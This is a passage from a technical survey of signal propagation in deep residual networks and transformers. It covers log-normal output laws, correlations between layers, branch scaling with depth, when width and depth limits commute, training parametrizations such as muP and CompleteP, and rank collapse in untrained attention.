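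Each layer multiplies the mean squared signal by roughly $\alpha^2+\lambda^2$. With $\alpha=\lambda=1$, the mean squared signal doubles at every layer and grows by a factor of about $10^{30}$ over 100 layers. One way to prevent this is to keep $\alpha=1$ and weaken the branches as the network gets deeper, so that the sum of $\lambda^2$ over all layers stays bounded. Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, proved that correctly scaled ReLU residual networks of this kind never develop the exponentially large variance in signal size that plain networks can have. Another way is to use fixed coefficients with $\alpha^2+\lambda^2=1$, for example $\alpha=\lambda=1/\sqrt2$, which some image-generating models use for their skip connections. This keeps the mean squared signal steady, but the variance still grows with $\tau$.

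### The log-normal law with skips

Li and colleagues write the output for an input $x$ as

$$z_{\text{out}}=\frac{|x|}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}}\,(\alpha^2+\lambda^2)^{d/2}\;e^{G/2}\;Z ,$$

where $Z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians and $G$ is a random number independent of $Z$. When $\alpha^2+\lambda^2=1$ and the input has $|x|^2=n_{\text{in}}$, $G$ is simply $\log\Phi$. In the proportional limit $G$ becomes Gaussian, so the output is a log-normal factor times a Gaussian vector, as in a plain ReLU network. If the growth factors of different layers were independent, the variance of $G$ would be

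$$\beta=\frac2n+\frac dn\,\frac{\lambda^2\,(4\alpha^2+5\lambda^2)}{(\alpha^2+\lambda^2)^2}.$$

The term $2/n$ comes from the first weight matrix and vanishes in the limit.

The rest of the formula follows from what one layer does to the squared length of the signal. Take $\alpha^2+\lambda^2=1$, and let

$$S_\ell=\frac{2\,|\varphi(z_\ell)|^2}{|z_\ell|^2},$$

which is twice the share of the squared signal that sits on neurons with positive values. A Gaussian matrix applied to a fixed vector gives a Gaussian vector of proportional length, so the layer multiplies the squared length by

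$$\alpha^2+2\alpha\lambda\sqrt{\frac{S_\ell}{n}}\;g_1+\lambda^2S_\ell\,\frac{|g|^2}{n},$$

where $g$ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector with $n$ entries. The middle term is the overlap between the copied input and the branch, and has variance $4\alpha^2\lambda^2/n$. In the last term, $|g|^2/n$ has variance $2/n$ and $S_\ell$ has variance about $3/n$, which add up to $5\lambda^4/n$. For $\alpha=\lambda=1/\sqrt2$ the sum is $\tfrac54+1$, so $\beta\approx2.25\,\tau$, compared with $5\tau$ in a plain ReLU network.

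This comparison makes skip connections look better than they are, because $\beta$ treats the layers as independent. The full statement is

$$G\;\approx\;\mathcal N\!\Big(-\frac\beta2+c\sum_\ell\big(\mathbb E[S_\ell]-1\big),\;\;\beta+c^2\sum_{\ell\neq\ell'}\mathrm{Cov}(S_\ell,S_{\ell'})\Big),\qquad c=\frac{\lambda^2}{\alpha^2+\lambda^2}.$$

Both sums are nonzero in a network with skip connections but zero in a plain network, where each layer's weight matrix sends the signal in a completely new direction.

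### Why the layers are correlated

A residual layer preserves part of the signal's direction. After $k$ layers, the cosine of the angle between the old signal and the new one is about $r^k$, with $r=\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2+\lambda^2}$. A neuron with a large positive value therefore tends to stay positive for several layers. If positive neurons hold more than half of the squared signal by chance, the ReLU passes on more than usual in this layer and the next few. The growth factors of neighbouring layers are therefore positively correlated, which makes their product more variable.

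Li and colleagues derive the size of this effect for layers $k$ apart:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S_\ell,S_{\ell+k})\approx\frac{2}{\pi n}\Big(3q\sqrt{1-q^2}+(1+2q^2)\arcsin q\Big),\qquad q=r^k .$$

For $\alpha=\lambda$ this is $1.95/n$ for adjacent layers, $1.33/n$ for layers two apart and $0.92/n$ for layers three apart, compared with a variance of $3/n$ for a single layer. The covariances decay exponentially with distance, so their sum stays proportional to $d/n$. This sum adds $3.2\,\tau$ to the variance of $G$, bringing the total to about $5.4\,\tau$, slightly more than the $5\tau$ of a network without skip connections.

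The table shows the variance of $G$ divided by $\tau$, as the formulas give it for $\alpha^2+\lambda^2=1$.

| Branch strength $\lambda^2$ | $\beta$ alone | With correlation between layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no skip) | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 5.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 1.4 |

Skip connections stabilize the signal of a standard ReLU residual network only when $\lambda^2$ is below roughly 0.44. When the branches are weak, correlation between layers accounts for most of the variance. Li and colleagues simulated networks with 150 layers and 150 neurons per layer across a range of $\lambda^2$, and the formulas accurately predicted the mean and variance of $G$.

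### Hypoactivation

In an untrained residual network, slightly fewer than half of the ReLUs are active, although symmetry would suggest exactly half. Li and colleagues call this hypoactivation. The cause is again the memory in the direction of the signal. Each branch adds a random vector whose length is proportional to $\sqrt{S_\ell}$. When few neurons are active, this vector is short and the direction changes less than usual, so the signal stays longer in states with low activity than in states with high activity. Over many layers, the average of $S_\ell$ settles a little below 1.

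The shortfall per layer is of order $1/n$. For $\alpha=\lambda$ the simulations of Li and colleagues put it at

$$\mathbb E[S_\ell]\approx1-\frac{1.75}{n}.$$

At width 50, the positive neurons thus carry about 48.2% of the squared signal instead of 50%. At width 1,000, the deficit is less than a tenth of a percentage point. That is too small to matter in any one layer, but over $\tau n$ layers it lowers the mean of $G$ by $0.88\,\tau$.

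Hypoactivation shrinks the signal by a factor of $e^{-0.88\tau}$, and the correlation between layers enlarges its mean by a factor of $e^{1.6\tau}$. The mean squared output therefore grows like $e^{0.72\tau}$. At $\tau=1$ it is about twice the infinite-width value, but the median of $\Phi$ is only about 0.14.

### The conjecture behind the theorem

The factorization into $e^{G/2}$ and an independent Gaussian vector is exact for a network of any size, because the first and last layers are Gaussian matrices without skips. The log-normal limit of $G$ holds under the assumption that the direction of the signal in each layer is nearly uniform over all directions, meaning that the mean and variance of $S_\ell$, and its covariances between layers, differ from the uniform case by a relative error of at most order $1/n$. The same error constant must hold at every depth, because the theorem involves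 a sum over $d$ layers.

Li and colleagues could not prove this. The direction of the signal performs a random walk on a sphere, with step sizes that depend on its position, and $n$ sets both the dimension of the sphere and the size of the steps. They supported the assumption with simulations of 200-layer networks with widths up to about 200. The error in the mean fell like $1/n$, and the errors in the variance and in the covariances between nearby layers fell like $1/n^2$, as the conjecture requires. In networks of 50 layers and 50 neurons, hypoactivation quickly reached a steady level, which is evidence that the error doesn't grow with depth. The constant 1.75 also comes from simulation, and they give no formula for it.

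### Finite networks compared with the Gaussian prediction

Li and colleagues found the proportional limit accurate in simulated networks of width 100 with ten outputs, $\alpha=\lambda=1/\sqrt2$, and depths of 1, 10 and 100. At these sizes, their formulas give the following standard deviations for $\log|z_{\text{out}}|^2$.

| Layers | $\tau$ | Infinite width | Standard residual network | With random signs |
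|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.47 | 2.36 | 1.58 |

The infinite-width value isn't zero because the vector of ten Gaussian outputs has a random length. The two theories nearly agree with one layer, but with ten layers the Gaussian theory predicts little more than half of the spread. With 100 layers it also gives the wrong typical size, since the mean of $G$ has dropped to about $-2$.

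In a second experiment they held $\tau$ at 1 and varied the width $n$. The error of the limit theorem shrank like $1/n$ for the variance of $G$ and like $1/n^2$ for its mean. The theory is therefore useful even at widths of about a hundred.

The Gaussian theory can greatly underestimate the variance of a single squared output. For an input of standard size, this variance is 2 at infinite width, whatever the depth, but the log-normal formula gives about 2,900 at $\tau=1$. Nearly all of that variance comes from rare networks with very large outputs, but the outputs for two inputs or two networks can still easily differ by orders of magnitude. Li and colleagues point out that dividing every neuron by the same constant does not reduce such differences.

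### Balanced ResNets and random signs

Correlated layers cause a problem because a positive neuron stays positive and so stays active. Li and colleagues break the link between being positive and being active in an architecture they call the Balanced ResNet. Before training, they assign each neuron in every layer one of two ReLUs at random with equal probability. One is the usual ReLU, which passes positive values, and the other blocks positive values and passes the size of negative ones. These assignments stay fixed throughout training.

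The signal still keeps much of its direction from one layer to the next. But whether a neuron is active now depends on an independent coin, so activity in one layer carries no information about activity in another. Hypoactivation and the covariance between layers both disappear exactly, and the theorem no longer needs the conjecture:

$$G\;\approx\;\mathcal N\!\Big(-\frac\beta2,\;\beta\Big).$$

The noise within each layer remains, including the part due to ReLU. At $\alpha=\lambda$, the variance of $G$ falls from $5.4\,\tau$ to $2.25\,\tau$, and the variance of a squared output at $\tau=1$ falls from about 2,900 to 27. Comparing $2.25\,\tau$ with $5\tau$ is therefore correct for Balanced ResNets, where skip connections reduce the variance at any branch strength.

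Because of the random signs in a Balanced ResNet, the derivative of the output with respect to one input entry has exactly the same distribution as the output for an input of length 1, so $\beta$ controls both.

In 2021 Li and colleagues tested whether the random signs harm training. Fully connected networks with 30 layers of 1,000 neurons performed about the same with and without them on two small image datasets. On CIFAR-10, one of the two, an 18-layer convolutional residual network reached 95.09% test accuracy without the signs and 95.08% with them, and a 101-layer one reached 94.93% without them and 94.70% with them. All of these networks are far wider than they are deep, so the tests show that the signs do little damage where they aren't needed. Li and colleagues did not test the very deep, narrow networks in which the signs should help.

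### Several inputs: the shaped residual network

The log-normal law describes one input at a time. For several, the unmodified ReLU again causes a collapse too fast for a stochastic equation, so Noci, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaped Transformer*, put the shaped ReLU $\varphi_s$ inside the branch:

$$z_{\ell+1}=\alpha z_\ell+\gamma\sqrt{\tfrac cn}\;W^{\text{post}}_\ell\,\varphi_s\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}W^{\text{pre}}_\ell z_\ell\Big),\qquad \alpha^2+\gamma^2=1 .$$

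Here $\gamma$ is the branch strength, $c$ is the usual constant that normalizes the activation function, and the branch has a weight matrix on each side of the activation function, as in the feedforward part of a transformer. The first matrix gives the activation function a fresh Gaussian input in every layer, so positive neurons do not tend to stay positive, and the proof does not rely on a conjecture.

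With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ fixed, the covariance matrix converges in the proportional limit to the solution of

$$d\Phi_t=\gamma^2\,b(\Phi_t)\,dt+\big(2\gamma^2\,\Sigma(\Phi_t)\big)^{1/2}dB_t ,$$

run for time $\tau$. The functions $b$ and $\Sigma$ are those of the Neural Covariance SDE that Li and colleagues derived for shaped networks without skips. The factor 2 reflects the two random matrices per layer. Since $\gamma^2$ multiplies the drift and the variance of the noise alike, it only changes the speed of the clock. A network of ratio $\tau$ with skips has the same limiting prior as one of ratio $\gamma^2\tau$ without them. With $\gamma^2=\tfrac12$, 100 residual layers behave at initialization like 50 layers of the same two-matrix kind with no skip connection.

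This exact equivalence depends on the shape of the branch. The overlap between copy and branch contributes $2\alpha^2\gamma^2\,\Sigma$ to the noise, and the branch alone contributes $2\gamma^4\,\Sigma$. These add up to $2\gamma^2\,\Sigma$ because $\alpha^2+\gamma^2=1$. A nearly linear branch with a single matrix would alone contribute only $\gamma^4\,\Sigma$, for a total of $\gamma^2(2-\gamma^2)\,\Sigma$. At $\gamma^2=\tfrac12$, the skip connection would remove a quarter of the noise and half of the drift.

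The correlation between two inputs follows from the same equation:

$$d\rho=\gamma^2\big[\nu(\rho)-\rho(1-\rho^2)\big]dt+\sqrt2\,\gamma\,(1-\rho^2)\,dB_t ,$$

with $\nu$ as in the shaped network without skips. Once $\tau$ is large, the gap $1-\rho$ typically shrinks like $e^{-2\gamma^2\tau}$. Skip connections of constant strength therefore delay correlation collapse without preventing it.

Noci and colleagues simulated 8,192 networks with 100 layers of 300 neurons and a starting correlation of 0.2, for several values of $\gamma$. The SDE closely matched the distribution of final correlations, and near-perfect alignment became more likely as $\gamma$ rose. According to the formula, one standard deviation of noise in either direction moves the correlation from 0.2 to $-0.55$ or $0.77$ at $\gamma=1$, and to 0.12 or 0.28 at $\gamma=0.1$.

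Setting $\gamma = 1/\sqrt d$ in these networks makes $\gamma^2\tau$ equal to $1/n$, so the noise vanishes as the width grows. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) proves that the covariance then has the same limit at any depth-to-width ratio, and *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) uses the same scaling to obtain a large-depth limit for training. When $\gamma$ is constant, the limit depends on $\tau$, and the depth and width limits do not commute.

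## Residual networks with branches that shrink with depth

When residual branches have constant strength, the limiting prior depends on $\tau$. The main alternative is to multiply every branch by $1/\sqrt d$, which removes this dependence and makes the depth and width limits commute.

### Why the ratio drops out

In the formula for $\beta$, the part of the log-signal's variance that treats layers as independent, a residual network contributes $\tau$ times a factor that depends on the branch coefficient $\lambda$. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda^2=1/d$ gives

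$$\beta=\frac2n+\frac dn\cdot\frac1d\cdot\frac{4+5/d}{(1+1/d)^2}\;\approx\;\frac6n .$$

The $d$ in the ratio cancels the $1/d$ in $\lambda^2$. Correlation between layers adds at most $3/n$, because fewer than $d^2$ pairs of layers contribute, each with a covariance of at most $3/n$, and their sum is multiplied by a prefactor just below $1/d^2$. The variance of the log-signal is therefore at most $9/n$ at any depth, which gives a standard deviation below 0.1 at width 1,000. Chance overlap between the copied signal and the branches contributes $4/n$ to the variance.

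### One covariance curve for every shape

*Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, by Soufiane Hayou and Greg Yang, covers ReLU networks of the form

$$z_\ell=z_{\ell-1}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d\,n}}\,W_\ell\,\varphi(z_{\ell-1}),\qquad \Phi_\ell^{\alpha\beta}=\frac1n\langle z_\ell^\alpha,z_\ell^\beta\rangle .$$

Hayou and Yang omit the factor $c=2$ that compensates for ReLU discarding half of the squared signal, so their branches are slightly weaker than those in the calculation above.

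A branch has mean zero, so on average it does not overlap with the copied signal. The covariance of two inputs therefore changes, on average, only by the inner product of their two branches, $\frac1d\cdot\frac1n\langle\varphi(z^\alpha),\varphi(z^\beta)\rangle$. In a wide network this equals $\frac1{2d}f(\rho)$ times the sizes of the two signals, where $f$ is the infinite-width rule by which a plain ReLU layer maps one correlation to the next. Measuring time as $t=\ell/d$ turns the recursion into an ordinary differential equation:

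$$\frac{d\Phi_t^{\alpha\beta}}{dt}=\tfrac12\,f(\rho_t)\sqrt{\Phi_t^{\alpha\alpha}\Phi_t^{\beta\beta}},\qquad 0\le t\le1 .$$

For a single input $f(1)=1$, so the squared signal grows like $e^{t/2}$ and ends 1.65 times as large as it began. The correlation follows

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\tfrac12\big(f(\rho)-\rho\big)=\frac1{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho\Big).$$

A plain ReLU layer changes the correlation by $f(\rho)-\rho$, while a layer here changes it by only $1/(2d)$ of that. Two inputs that start at right angles end with a correlation of about 0.14 at any large depth, whereas 100 plain layers bring it above 0.99. Time always runs to 1 here, rather than to $\tau$ as in the proportional limit, and extra layers only make the steps smaller.

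Hayou and Yang prove that the root-mean-square distance between the random covariance and this curve is at most

$$C\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt d}\Big)$$

in every layer, with a constant that depends only on the inputs. The bound holds for any shape, so the limits commute in the strong sense. They also prove that each neuron's value becomes Gaussian at the same rate and that any two neurons become independent. The limiting prior is a Gaussian process whose kernel comes from solving the differential equation.

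Hayou later improved the bound to $C(1/\sqrt n+1/d)$ by taking the width to infinity before the depth, reversing the order of the earlier proof. When the depth goes to infinity first, the network becomes a random process, and replacing its layers by continuous time introduces an error of order $1/\sqrt d$. This error is only of order $1/d$ when the width goes first, because the covariance is then already deterministic. At infinite width, a network with five layers multiplies the squared signal by 1.61 and one with 50 layers by 1.64, compared with 1.65 in the infinite-depth limit. Finite width is therefore usually the main source of error.

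Simulations match these predictions. Hayou and Yang used widths and depths of 5, 50 and 500 and drew 10,000 random networks for each combination. At 500 layers of 500 neurons, the values of a last-layer neuron were close to Gaussian, while those in a plain ReLU network of the same size had heavy tails. They also checked the covariance curve in networks with depth and width up to 5,000. Hayou then set $d=n$ and increased both from 5 to 4,000. The distribution of the covariance narrowed around the predicted value in networks with $1/\sqrt d$ branches, but stayed spread out in a shaped network without skip connections and in a shaped residual network with constant branches.

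Not every branch needs the same factor. If $a_\ell$ multiplies branch $\ell$, the mean squared signal grows by

$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{d}\Big(1+\frac{a_\ell^2}{2}\Big),$$

which stays bounded exactly when the sum of the $a_\ell^2$ does. Hayou proves that the limits commute for two large families of such factors. If the squares add up to 1 and no single one is too large, the covariance follows the same curve, though the clock may run faster in some layers than in others. If the factors fall with the layer's position, as in $a_\ell=1/\ell$, the first few layers do nearly all the work and the later ones barely change the covariance.

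When all branches are multiplied by the same factor $d^{-\gamma}$, the signal explodes for $\gamma<\tfrac12$. For $\gamma>\tfrac12$, the hidden layers leave the covariance of the inputs unchanged in the limit. If we consider only the untrained network, $\gamma=\tfrac12$ is the only useful exponent, but this conclusion changes when we also consider training.

### The same drift as in a shaped network

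The equation for $\rho$ is the drift $\nu(\rho)$ of a shaped ReLU network with $(c_+-c_-)^2=1$. Li and Nica point out this match and use it to explain why the order of the limits matters in one architecture but not the other. They write the match for the whole covariance matrix, where the residual network has an extra term $\tfrac12\Phi^{\alpha\beta}$. This term makes the signal grow but cancels out of the correlation.

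A shaped layer bends the signal slightly and then multiplies all of it by a random matrix:

$$z_{\ell+1}\approx\frac1{\sqrt n}W_\ell\Big(z_\ell+\frac1{\sqrt d}\,h(z_\ell)\Big),$$

where $h$ is the bent part of the activation function. At infinite width the random matrix preserves all lengths and angles, so replacing it by the identity doesn't change the limit. What remains is $z_\ell+h(z_\ell)/\sqrt d$, which is a residual layer without its weights.

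At finite width, a shaped network also accumulates noise of order $\tau$, because the entire signal passes through a random matrix at every layer. In a residual network only the branch passes through a random matrix, and the total noise is of order $1/n$. The bend in the activation function contributes the same total drift in both. Li and Nica conclude that the dependence on the order of the limits comes from the product of random matrices and not from the activation function. They add that two networks with the same covariance at initialization will probably train differently.

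### Infinite depth at fixed width

Hayou (2022), in *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks*, keeps the width fixed and lets only the depth grow. In a plain network the signal then dies out. With $1/\sqrt d$ branches, the layer recursion is a step-by-step simulation of the stochastic equation

$$dX_t=\frac{|\varphi(X_t)|}{\sqrt n}\,dB_t,\qquad 0\le t\le1,$$

where $X_t$ is the list of the $n$ values in layer $td$ and $B_t$ is a Brownian motion in $n$ dimensions. The limiting prior is the distribution of this process at $t=1$, and it depends strongly on the activation function.

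The dependence is easiest to see in a network with one neuron per layer. With ReLU, a negative starting value never changes, because the branch is zero, while a positive one is multiplied by the log-normal factor $e^{-t/2+B_t}$. Hayou constructs an unusual activation function for which the final value is a fixed nonlinear function of a Gaussian variable. At infinite width, the distribution is Gaussian for all the usual activation functions, and the choice of function affects only its covariance.

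For a ReLU network of any width, Hayou shows that

$$\log\frac{|\varphi(X_t)|}{|\varphi(X_0)|}=\frac{\hat B_t}{\sqrt n}+\frac1n\int_0^t\Big(\frac{N_s}{2}-1\Big)ds ,$$

where $\hat B_t$ is a one-dimensional Brownian motion and $N_s$ is the number of active neurons at time $s$. The Brownian term has variance $t/n$, in line with the count above. The integral is random too, since $N_s$ is, so the norm is only approximately log-normal. In 5,000 simulated networks with 100 layers, the log-normal shape still fitted well at width 2.

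The average of this logarithm changes sign at a small width. Among networks with at least one active neuron at the start, it grows per unit of time by

$$\frac{1}{4(1-2^{-n})}-\frac1n ,$$

which is $-0.048$ for three neurons and $0.017$ for four. So the signal typically shrinks in networks with up to three neurons per layer and grows in wider ones.

The hidden state of a ReLU residual network stops changing if all its neurons are negative in the same layer, since every later branch is then zero. In networks of finite depth this can happen at any layer. Hayou proves that in the infinite-depth limit it happens only in networks whose neurons all start out negative, which are a fraction $2^{-n}$ of networks of width $n$. In that limit the random updates are so small that the last active neurons never reach zero.

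As the width then grows, the neurons become independent and Gaussian, with variance $e^{t/2}|x|^2/n_{\text{in}}$. Taking the width to infinity first gives the same variance. Hayou writes $e^t$ in the theorem for that order, but his discussion and the product $(1+\frac1{2d})^d$ both give $e^{t/2}$. The limits therefore commute at least in the weak sense, and Hayou and Yang's 2023 theorem strengthened this to all shapes.

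### Scaling rules for training

Training needs rules for setting learning rates as well as initial weights. Searching for the best learning rate on the largest models takes too much compute, so engineers would like to find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This is known as hyperparameter transfer, and it works only if the best learning rate stays the same as the model grows.

The standard rule for scaling with width is the maximal-update parametrization, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced. The scaling used so far divides the last layer's sum by $\sqrt n$, so a change of order $1/\sqrt n$ in each neuron is enough to change the output by order 1. The neurons in a wide network therefore barely change, and the network learns almost no features. μP divides the last sum by $n$ and adjusts the learning rate to match. The output of the untrained network is then close to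 zero, and each neuron has to change by order 1 for the output to change by order 1. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, credits Yang and colleagues with showing in 2021 that settings tuned under μP transfer between models of different widths.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues extended the rule to depth in *Tensor Programs VI*, as did Bordelon and colleagues using dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics. Both groups multiplied the branches by $1/\sqrt d$, and Yang's group called the combination of this factor with the rule depth-μP. According to *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025), this scaling lets hyperparameters transfer across depth too.

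Both groups also noticed a weakness that appears when a branch contains a hidden layer. If training has to change the output by order 1, each layer needs to contribute about $1/d$, because the changes in different layers point in a common direction and add up. With a prefactor of $1/\sqrt d$, a branch supplies this when its internal values change by about $1/\sqrt d$. The activation function is approximately linear over such small changes, so the trained branch behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. Chizat calls this the lazy ODE regime.

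A prefactor of $1/d$ (the case $\gamma=1$) removes the problem, because each branch must then change by order 1 to contribute its share. This case looked useless at initialization because the $d$ untrained branches, which act as random vectors of relative size $1/d$, add up to only $1/\sqrt d$. The network starts out computing roughly the identity and learns its function during training.

Dey and colleagues proposed this rule, called CompleteP, in 2025 for networks whose branches are about as wide as the copied signal. According to Chizat, their experiments suggest that the linearization under $1/\sqrt d$ scaling hurts performance, and transformers with $1/d$ branches could reach optimal performance on large-scale language modelling.

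### Limits of the training process with $1/d$ branches

Chizat's analysis separates two widths that the earlier sections treated as one. The embedding width $n$ is the length of the signal that the skip connection copies, and the branch width $n_b$ is the number of neurons inside each branch. Chizat proves that, with $n$ and the number of training steps fixed, the network converges to the same limit as depth grows for any $n_b$, even $n_b = 1$. Neighbouring layers receive nearly the same signal, so their neurons average out as if they were in one wide layer.

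Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let the embedding width grow as well. After a bounded number of steps of gradient descent with a form of clipping, the distance between the network and its limit is at most of order

$$\frac1d+\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_b\,d}}+\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

The theorem requires that neither $n$ nor $\log d$ grow faster than $n_b$, so depth can be far larger than width. The ratio $n/(n_bd)$ does matter, because the network approached a different limit in the paper's simulations when this ratio tended to a positive constant. If the two widths are equal, the ratio is $1/d$, which tends to zero as depth grows.

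Their experiments used 50-layer tanh networks up to 2,000 neurons wide, trained for 15 steps on ten random examples. The errors in the hidden layers shrank at the rates in the bound. The error in the output shrank faster, and they conjecture that the middle term of the bound has no square root for the output.

The conjectured rate implies that, for a given number of parameters, a network approximates its limit most closely when both widths grow like the square of the depth. Doubling the depth then means quadrupling the widths, which multiplies the parameter count by 32 and halves $\tau$. A model scaled this way moves away from the proportional limit as it grows. This shape may not be the one that performs best. The constants in the bound grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a long training run.

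### Limits of the training process with $1/\sqrt d$ branches

When branches are scaled by $1/\sqrt d$, the random initial weights still matter in the limit, which makes training harder to analyse. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposes of the weight matrices used in the forward pass, but calculations at infinite width usually treat the forward and backward matrices as independent. Yao and colleagues examine that assumption for networks with one weight matrix per branch.

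At initialization, reusing the forward weights in the backward pass changes each entry of the gradient by a mean squared amount of order $1/n$, uniformly in depth. After one training step, a correlation between forward and backward signals remains at infinite width, but each layer contributes only order $1/d^2$, so the total is of order $1/d$ and vanishes as depth grows. Yao and colleagues replace the backward weights with independent copies and obtain a pair of stochastic equations, one running forwards through the layers and one backwards, that describe how features evolve during training. They prove convergence when width goes to infinity before depth, provided certain covariance matrices stay invertible.

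To check the shortcut, they trained networks of width 128 on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with independent initial weights in the backward pass. The two training curves nearly coincided at moderate depths when the branches were scaled by $1/\sqrt d$, but stayed apart without the depth factor. After 30 passes through the data, the distance from the limit fell with both width and depth. This suggests that the limits commute during training, though their theorem covers taking the limits in only one order.

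Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, prove this for networks without an activation function. Their network has one output and starts from the weights of μP. Gradient descent adjusts the hidden layers to fit a target $y_\star$ for a single input with $q_0=|x|^2/n_{\text{in}}$. With learning rate $\eta$, the output after one step tends to

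$$\eta\,y_\star\,q_0\,e$$

as width and depth grow, whatever their ratio. Here $e\approx2.718$ is the total growth that $d$ layers with branches of strength $1/\sqrt d$ produce.

This convergence holds in probability, so large deviations become rare, but after a single gradient step the mean squared output at any fixed width diverges as depth grows. Zhang and Hayou trace this to exceptional networks in which one weight per layer is large enough to stretch the signal by a factor of $1+\frac1{4n}$. Such a network has probability roughly $e^{-d^2/8n}$, but its first gradient update is exponentially large in every layer, and the next forward pass multiplies $d$ of these updates together. The squared output reaches about $e^{d^2/n}$, which more than makes up for the small probability.

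Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, removes the problem. With clipping, the root-mean-square distance to the limit after any fixed number of steps is at most of order $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt d$. The result extends to several inputs and outputs. The width rate of $1/\sqrt n$ is the best possible, but experiments suggest that the true depth rate is $1/d$.

Zhang and Hayou tested five shapes, from networks twice as deep as wide to networks twenty times as wide as deep. They trained the networks on a small synthetic regression task and on HIGGS, a dataset for classifying particle collisions. The outputs of the five shapes differed in small networks and converged as the networks grew. To measure the rates of convergence, they held depth or width at 12,288 and varied the other. On the synthetic task, the outputs also converged with ReLU, tanh and three other activation functions,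 in networks whose smaller dimension was at most 256. No proof covers these nonlinear cases with branches scaled by $1/\sqrt d$.

### Whether width-first theory is enough

Hayou and Yang conclude that calculations that take the width to infinity first remain valid for residual networks whose depth is comparable to their width. They regard $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the depth, as the natural scaling for the branches, because stronger branches make the output explode. They think the opposite finding, that the depth and width limits do not commute, applies to standard residual networks only if the branches are strong enough to make the output explode.

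The objection is correct when the skip coefficient $\alpha$ is 1, but it does not apply to networks with $\alpha^2+\lambda^2=1$, which depend on $\tau$ without exploding. Hayou describes these as plain networks in disguise because the skip connection shrinks its input a little at every layer, so the direct contribution of any one layer fades exponentially with depth.

The case for keeping the ratio is that such networks are in use and that shrinking the branches is a choice that affects learning. Li and Nica note that shaped networks in the proportional limit learn features without μP's changes of scale. They leave open which of the two ways of weakening a layer trains better.

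The theorems don't conflict. For a network with weak branches of fixed strength and many more than $1/\lambda^2$ layers, the formulas that Li and colleagues derived for constant-strength branches give a log-signal variance of about $15\,\lambda^2\tau$, which depends on the depth-to-width ratio $\tau$ multiplied by the branch strength $\lambda^2$. The table applies the same formulas to 1,000 layers of 1,000 neurons.

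| Coefficients | Variance of the log-signal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha^2=\lambda^2=0.5$ | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| $\alpha=1,\ \lambda^2=0.01$ | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| $\alpha=1,\ \lambda^2=1/d=0.001$ | 0.0085 | 0.09 |

The middle row shows the effect of setting $\lambda=0.1$ for a network of 100 layers, where it equals $1/\sqrt d$, and then making the network ten times deeper without changing $\lambda$. The variance rises about fifteenfold, and the mean squared signal grows by a factor of about 21,000 instead of 2.7. Width-first theory predicts this growth correctly but not the spread around it.

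## Transformers: attention in the proportional limit, and the ratios used in practice

In the networks considered so far, each input passes through the layers on its own. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and combines information across them in every block. Its state after block $\ell$ is a matrix $X_\ell$ with one row of $n$ numbers for each of the $m$ tokens. The covariance matrix $\Phi=X_\ell X_\ell^\top/n$ now measures similarity between tokens of the same sequence, and correlation collapse means that their representations become indistinguishable.

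### Why untrained attention makes tokens alike

A transformer block has an attention part and a feedforward part, each with its own skip connection. The feedforward part applies the same small network to every token separately. Attention mixes the tokens. With a single attention head (real models run several in parallel), it computes

$$Y_\ell=\tfrac1n\,X_\ell W^Q_\ell\,(X_\ell W^K_\ell)^{\top},\qquad A_\ell=\operatorname{softmax}(Y_\ell/T),\qquad X_{\ell+1}=\lambda X_\ell+\gamma\,A_\ell X_\ell\,\tfrac1{\sqrt n}W^V_\ell .$$

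The matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$ map each token to a query and a key, both vectors of length $n_k$. The score $Y^{\alpha\beta}$ is the inner product of token $\alpha$'s query and token $\beta$'s key. Softmax with temperature $T$ divides the scores by $T$, exponentiates them, and divides each row by its sum, so row $\alpha$ of $A_\ell$ holds positive weights that add up to 1. Token $\alpha$ receives the average of all tokens under these weights, multiplied by the value matrix $W^V$. A higher $T$ makes the weights more even. The standard choice $T=\sqrt{n_k}$ keeps the spread of the scaled scores at order 1.

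Before training, the scores carry no information about which tokens matter. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, assume that every weight equals $1/m$. They prove that this becomes exact as $n_k$ grows, and their simulations with about 512 dimensions agree well with the resulting formulas. Under this assumption the branch adds the same vector to every token, namely the average token multiplied by the value matrix. That vector cancels when one token is subtracted from another, so

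$$x^\alpha_{\ell+1}-x^\beta_{\ell+1}=\lambda\,\big(x^\alpha_\ell-x^\beta_\ell\big).$$

If $\lambda^2+\gamma^2=1$, the average token keeps its expected squared size while the differences between tokens shrink. At $\lambda^2=\tfrac12$, the squared distance between any two tokens halves at every layer and falls to about a thousandth of its initial value after ten layers. Researchers call this rank collapse because $X_\ell$ approaches a rank-one matrix with identical rows. Making the network wider does not slow this collapse.

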